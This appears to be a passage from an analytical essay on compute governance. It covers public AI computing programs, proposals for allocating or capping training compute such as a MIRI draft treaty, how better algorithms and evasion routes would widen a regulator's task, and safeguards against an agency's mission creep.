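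Chinese officials have also tried to influence demand. They discouraged large technology companies from buying certain Nvidia chips in 2025 and, according to Reuters, told state-funded data centers to use domestic ones. American controls had already made foreign chips harder to get, and this guidance pushed more buyers toward SMIC's limited output. If officials then began allocating that output, they would be responding to a shortage that their own guidance had helped create, which is the mechanism Mises described. But the government also wanted domestic suppliers for their own sake, and SMIC's production problems would have caused a shortage anyway.

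### Sharing time on public computers

Public computing programs allocate training compute only on machines that a government has bought, rented or accepted as a donation. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, asks experts to judge applications for its largest awards by scientific quality, likely impact and how well the project would use the machine. Time goes to the highest-ranked projects until it runs out. Small companies that want to try out an AI project can get a modest amount of time after a quick check, first come, first served.

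The EU has expanded EuroHPC's mandate since founding it in 2018. The body was due to run until the end of 2026, but the EU replaced its founding regulation in 2021 and extended EuroHPC to 2033. In 2024 the EU added "AI factories", which give start-ups and other companies access to computers suited to training AI models. The member states openly voted for these changes to meet new demand for AI, not to evade the old rules.

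Britain's AI Research Resource still allocates computing time, but officials have gained more discretion over who gets it and why. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and researchers apply for time through calls with published criteria. The government gave its AI Safety Institute priority access in 2023. In January 2025 it accepted a recommendation to appoint program directors with considerable freedom to direct computing time toward national priorities.

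The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot began in January 2024 under the same executive order that required AI developers to report large training runs. It gives American researchers and teachers access to government computers and to computing time donated by companies. When Trump revoked the order a year later, the reporting duty ended but the pilot continued, and in 2025 the National Science Foundation asked for proposals to run a longer-term program. Olson's theory explains these different outcomes fairly well, since researchers wanted to keep the pilot and few companies wanted to keep the reporting duty.

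India relies more on private suppliers. The IndiaAI Mission pays part of the cost when approved users rent chips from private data centers. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a large language model and awarded it 4,096 H100s for six months. With the same assumptions about speed and use as before, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the figure for GPT-4. The government therefore gave one company enough computing power for a very large training run without ordering any other company to give up chips.

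A public program has much less to control than a wartime allocator because its refusals don't stop other suppliers from serving the applicant. If EuroHPC rejects a start-up, the start-up can still rent chips from a cloud company. EuroHPC doesn't need to prevent this, fix the cloud company's prices or check whether other firms are hoarding chips. It only has to make sure that successful applicants use their computing time as promised. India has somewhat more to supervise because it must also check that private suppliers deliver the chips it subsidizes.

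A program can still last a long time when the government owns the supply, as the state-owned pubs in Carlisle showed. A public computer needs staff and electricity, and it needs replacing after about five years, so its users regularly have a reason to ask for more money. These programs will probably keep using only a narrow set of powers but be hard to close.

### What four years can show

The chip controls are only four years old, and the emergency that justified them, competition with China, isn't over. The main test of the ratchet effect is whether the controls would shrink if that competition ended, and nobody can observe that yet. The emergency preparedness clause of the Defense Production Act would also have looked unimportant four years after Congress added it.

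The public programs are too young for their restraint so far to be strong evidence that they will not expand. Suppose a program has a 5% chance each year of gaining a power over private computing. The chance that it gains none is 81% over four years, but only 21% over thirty. Even a program that will probably expand eventually is therefore likely to show no expansion in its first few years.

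## Would an agency allocating training compute expand its scope?

Several writers have proposed agencies that would divide training compute among developers or limit its use. Whether such an agency would expand depends mainly on its task. An agency that shares out scarce chips should have less to do as factories catch up with demand, while one that prevents dangerous training would have more to do, because better algorithms let developers build the same system with less computation each year.

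### What the proposals would control

Two of the proposals rely on the Defense Production Act. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the President could already use Title I of the Act to allocate chip capacity, cloud computing and electricity for data centers. Baker would reserve allocation for an emergency, such as a war or a sudden AI breakthrough by a rival country. He calls the wording of the allocation power "broad, if not breathtaking" and wants Congress to clarify it before anyone needs it. He found almost no use of the power since the Korean War, although FEMA relied on it for the 2020 hold on mask exports.

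*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge 2024) proposes that the government buy AI chips under Title III, use Title I to get them ahead of other customers, and build a public alternative to the large cloud companies. At Dodge's top price of $30,000 a chip, $600 million would buy 20,000 H100s. Under the same assumptions about speed and use as in the earlier examples, these could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a 90-day training run, three times the figure for GPT-4.

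Dodge's paper shows how a mandate could widen before the agency exists. He notes that similar legal reasoning could cover cabling and less advanced chips. He adds renewable energy as a purpose, because the Act favors renewables and AI could help choose sites for wind farms. He also hopes that a cloud mainly for government use will grow to serve researchers and the public.

Belfield's plan has four parts: domestic regulation of the largest training runs, an international agency to monitor that regulation, an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries without certified regulation, and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would do frontier training themselves. He expects the domestic rules to grow in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a planned run and might later need its approval, while reports on data centers could lead to inspections. He thinks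 the first institutions will create "internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes" and counts this as an advantage, whereas McKie described much the same process as a trap for regulators.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop training above a threshold. Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on the operations they perform, a registry would track the chips, and governments could set production quotas.

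*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most far-reaching proposal, a draft treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for those above 10²². Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The treaty would also cover chip factories and some AI research.

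| Proposal | Goods | Powers | Purposes | End condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | Chips, cloud computing, electricity | Allocation in an emergency; priorities, subsidies and surveys sooner | National security | None beyond the Act's sunset clause |
| Dodge | AI chips, perhaps cabling and lesser chips | Purchases, priority over other buyers | Defense, competition, renewable energy | None |
| Belfield | Advanced chips, the largest training runs | Approvals, audits, limits on chip imports, a joint project | Security, safety, shared benefits | Aims at a lasting regime |
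| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips, components, large training runs | Limits built into chips, licenses, a registry, quotas | Prevent uncontrollable AI | Described as temporary |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, chipmaking equipment, training, research | Bans, inspections, approval of methods, production limits | Prevent superintelligence | A judgment that the danger is over, possibly after decades |

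### Telling when a chip shortage is over

Anyone can observe the end of a chip shortage. If buyers who once waited a year for chips can get them in a month, an agency that allocates chips has little left to do. Dodge thinks supply pressure may ease in the long run as chipmakers expand. The raw materials committees of the Korean War stopped proposing shares when supplies recovered, and a compute allocator could do the same.

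An agency allocating training compute might never see the shortage end if it measured it by counting unmet applications. A laboratory with twice as many chips can usually train a bigger model or run more experiments, whereas a shipyard can use only so much steel. A better condition for ending allocation would be based on delivery times, such as chips arriving within a month of being ordered for two quarters in a row.

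For an agency that prevents dangerous training, plentiful chips would make the job harder.

### How better algorithms enlarge the task

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. An agency that wants to stop anyone from building it has to lower its compute threshold just as fast.

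The threefold rate is an average from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and single advances can be larger. The same study found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about 7.2 on its own.

The table below adds two faster rates, which are only illustrations. At the sixfold rate, the field would make an advance almost as big as the transformer every year. At the sixteenfold rate, each year would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the threefold rate. That pace is conceivable if AI systems take over much of AI research. The compute needed for a particular dangerous capability could also fall more slowly than average.

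| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of the chips | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $960 million | The largest AI companies and a few governments |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | $36 million | Dozens of companies and national laboratories |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | $4.5 million | Probably hundreds of companies and universities |
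| Sixteenfold | 2.4 × 10²² | 8 | $240,000 | Many research groups and small firms |

The chip numbers and costs use the same assumptions as the public cloud example. The last column is a rough guess from cost, which can be checked against two other estimates. Belfield expected regulation of frontier training to involve 5 to 10 very large companies. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 to 100 by mid-2025, and some developers had trained several of them. Developers can also rent chips, so more of them could train these models than the purchase prices suggest.

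At the sixteenfold rate, the run would need only half of the 16 H100s that the MIRI treaty would leave unmonitored. Scher and colleagues note that at the threefold rate, the size of cluster an agency must monitor also falls by a factor of three each year. The limit would drop from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, and 0.6 after three, so a single chip would then exceed it. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

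The proposed treaty would restrict research that makes training more efficient, including work on better training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The restrictions could later extend to kinds of AI that work differently from today's. The agency would have to decide which ideas people may work on, though it would not have to inspect home computers. Because the treaty grants these powers at the outset, using them would not be scope creep, but an agency that began with only a compute threshold would face pressure to acquire them later.

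Other proposals let officials lower the threshold themselves. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) would let an international agency lower it to compensate for better algorithms. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the threshold, perhaps whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. They cite the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Under rules like these, the agency would regulate more people while its aim stayed the same.

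### A threshold that follows the largest models

Belfield's threshold would rise over time so that it continued to cover only a few developers. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, or roughly quadrupled each year. A threshold that rose at that rate would go from 10²⁶ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three years. If efficiency improved threefold each year, training the system that first worried the agency's founders would by then take about 1/1,700 of the threshold. The agency would stay small, but it would no longer prevent anyone from building that system.

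This is a reasonable way to examine the most capable models first and give governments time to prepare before others catch up, but it doesn't keep a particular capability from spreading. A threshold that stays at 10²⁶ covers more developers as training runs get larger, yet still misses the system that now takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ to train.

### Ways around a limit on training

A developer that can't carry out a large training run has several substitutes. It can train an existing model further, or use distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. It can also spend more computation on inference, the work a finished model does when it answers a question, or split the training among several data centers, some of them abroad.

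Each substitute would give the agency a reason to extend its rules, much as the foreign rental trade led BIS to extend American chip controls. The MIRI treaty already includes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Scher and colleagues also say that once a model is dangerous to use, governments have to control inference as well as training. The agency would then deal with far more businesses, because many more run models than train large ones.

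Ansari notes that a customer whom one cloud company turns away can spread its computing across others. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a developer carries out 2 × 10²³ at each of ten companies, its total is twice the limit, but each company sees only a fifth of the limit. To detect this, the agency would need customer records from all ten.

All this fits the theory of evasion better than Mises's account of shortages, since a cap on training doesn't make chips for inference scarce. An agency that allocates steel can tolerate a little evasion, but one that believes a single training run could kill everyone can't tolerate any, so it would probably extend its rules on much weaker evidence.

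### Power, memory and information

Chips need electricity and memory, so an agency that allocated scarce compute could run short of both, as the War Production Board did with valves after it had secured the steel. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. If the agency approved chips for such a run but had no authority over electricity, the chips might sit idle. Baker can imagine the government using the Defense Production Act's energy provision to supply data centers, so officials might not need a new law.

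A safety agency would track these inputs to find hidden chips, whether or not the inputs were scarce. The MIRI treaty would track high-bandwidth memory from the factory. It would also control sales of many non-AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and define "advanced" broadly enough to include chips common in cars and household electronics.

Determining what chips are used for could require more intrusive powers. Ansari explains that electricity use can reveal a large computing job but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that combines several signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 large jobs are AI training, and the software classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 others, so most of the agency's investigations would concern work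 outside its mandate.

Under the MIRI treaty, developers would have to show inspectors all the code and data for any training run that needs approval. The agency could also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Trade and intelligence officials would find these records useful, so the agency's purposes could widen without it gaining any new power.

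### Claimants and exemptions

If an agency allocated compute, universities, ministries and start-ups would each want a guaranteed share, and those that got one would defend it. If the agency allocated chips based on past use, as the first oil allocation rules did with fuel, it would favor the companies that were already largest.

Safety rules can favor large companies too. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that big firms can afford compliance costs that small laboratories often can't, and that regulators depend on these firms for much of their evidence. But a ban like MIRI's would hurt the leading developers most, so they would have good reason to fight it. Olson's theory predicts that firms will defend controls that protect them from competitors, and a licensing system is more likely than a ban to provide that protection.

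Exemptions could attract other claimants. The MIRI treaty would let the agency's head exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objected. Drug companies and car makers would have the same reason to apply as the small refiners who sought extra entitlements in the 1970s. Each exemption would narrow the ban but give officials more discretion. After enough applications, an agency set up to count computing operations would be judging the merits of medical and transport projects.

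### Deciding that the danger is over

Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also want experts to agree that the methods work and governments to have strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical stability. Each addition is reasonable, but an agency founded to prevent human extinction could then stay open because unemployment was high.

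Disagreement between governments would tend to keep existing limits in place. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, and each could veto a change. If the United States wanted to raise the threshold and China did not, the old threshold would remain.

Emergency changes have a better default because they would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. The agency's head could use one to lower a threshold or redefine restricted research immediately. However, the article that grants this power doesn't prohibit the head from making the same change again.

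### Compute and Allied shipping

The Allied Maritime Transport Council came to review nearly every import because every import needed a ship. Many activities also need compute, including drug research, banking, weather forecasting and weapons design. An agency that allocated all of a country's AI chips would have to weigh these activities against one another.

Companies can also switch chips between uses, as the Allies could with ships. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for medical research. The agency gives it another 4,000 for that research, and the company moves its own 4,000 to a commercial chatbot, so the agency has in effect supplied the chatbot. To prevent this, the agency would have to supervise all 14,000 chips.

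Enforcing a cap on training is much simpler than allocating chips. An inspector has to find out whether a run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, but doesn't have to decide whether a medical model is worth more than a chatbot. The comparison with shipping is therefore strong for an agency that allocates chips and weak for one that only enforces a cap, at least until it starts granting many exemptions.

### Why compute may be easier to contain

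Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an agency could watch a handful of factories instead of thousands of customers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine critical to producing them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips are also easier to count and label than steel or coal.

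These advantages may fade. Ansari thinks the period when chipmaking is concentrated enough for controls built into hardware is getting shorter. Counting chips also gets harder when data centers are small. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and think those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

AI chips typically last only a few years, which could make an agency that allocates them easier to close. If it controlled only one generation, it would soon be allocating old chips, and the legislature could let it lapse instead of extending its authority to the next generation. Obsolescence would help less in closing a safety agency, because better algorithms make old chips more capable of dangerous training.

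AI companies also have the money to resist. Baker lists six likely legal challenges to using the Defense Production Act for AI, including claims that the use has little to do with national defense or violates free speech. Rival agencies would resist too. In the United States, the Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments all have a stake in chips or data centers, and they might limit a new agency as firmly as other agencies limited Harold Ickes's control of oil in 1942. Overall government control could still grow if each department expanded its own part.

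### Whether compute measures the danger

Gupta and Reddie dispute the idea that national security risk rises with training compute. They point out that Ukrainian forces use modest hardware to run models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models on chips that complied with American export rules. They argue that the debate over controls shifted from security toward industrial bargaining because Washington never clearly defined the harm it wanted to prevent.

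The Ukrainian example is good evidence that compute is a poor measure of military danger in general. It matters less to MIRI's case, which concerns AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The Chinese models are more relevant, but they show only that limits on chip performance can fail. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the figure Scher and colleagues use, so their treaty would have banned it.

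Gupta and Reddie would rather regulate AI that causes, or is immediately capable of causing, physical, digital or psychological harm. They propose regularly updated tests that look at data and algorithms as well as compute. Their approach is closer to what governments worry about, but it would give an agency a much wider mandate. Officials can argue for years about whether a model is capable of psychological harm, because that question is more open to interpretation than a count of operations.

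### Safeguards for a compute agency

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, argues for governing compute and proposes guardrails. These would exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, protect privacy, allow compute controls only where acting in advance is justified, require regular review of which technology to control, and attach substantive and procedural protections to every control.

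Excluding small users is probably the best protection against an agency that reaches into everyday life. It also conflicts most directly with the efficiency example, because a dangerous training run could eventually be small enough to be excluded. The table compares these guardrails with safeguards from other proposals and with an end condition based on delivery times.

| Safeguard | What it would restrain | How it could fail |
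|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI computing | Spread to ordinary users and other industries | Dangerous runs become small |
| Privacy protections | Use of the agency's records for other purposes | Some of the technology isn't ready |
| Act in advance only where justified | Approval requirements for low-risk work | Officials treat uncertainty as enough justification |
| Regular review of controlled chips | Controls on outdated chips | A review can add goods as well as remove them |
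| Courts and appeals | Powers the law doesn't grant; unfair treatment of claimants | Broad wording leaves little to enforce |
| Sunset clause | Survival through inertia | Routine renewals |
| End condition based on delivery times | Allocation after a shortage ends | No equivalent for dangerous training |
| Emergency changes lapse after 30 days | Expansion by officials alone | Officials repeat the change |

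Informal pressure could get around most of these safeguards. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get what it wants through consultation, because companies know that the legal power exists. When a company gives up chips voluntarily, there is no order that it can appeal or that will expire. Requiring the agency to publish its informal requests would help, though firms and officials might prefer to keep them private.

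The right length for a sunset clause depends on the agency's task. The one-year limit that H.R. 7688 proposed for controlling a civilian market would suit a chip shortage. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations securely would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread, so a safety agency that relied on them might need 5.5 to 8 years before its main tool worked. A shorter sunset would force a vote before anyone could judge the results. There is also only weak evidence that sunset clauses close agencies.

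Putting chip allocation and the prevention of dangerous training in separate laws would also help. A single agency that did both could cite the danger as a reason to keep allocating chips after the shortage ended. Claimants who wanted to keep their shares could make the same argument.

### A mandate too narrow to work

An agency can also fail because its founders give it too little power. Britain's import bans of 1916, for example, achieved only a small part of the cuts the shipping committee had asked for. A compute agency with authority only over new domestic training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would miss further training of existing models, runs in foreign data centers and systems that had come to need less compute than the threshold. It could still publish a reassuring list of inspections, the kind of false comfort Gupta and Reddie warn about.

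Founders could reduce both risks by deciding in advance how far the agency may expand. A law might let officials lower the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP when tests show that smaller runs can produce the same dangerous capability, but require a new vote before they lower it further or restrict research. The agency would reach that floor in a little over four years at the threefold efficiency rate, or in about 20 months at the sixteenfold rate. The legislature would then have to either let the agency regulate far more people or accept that it could no longer do its job.
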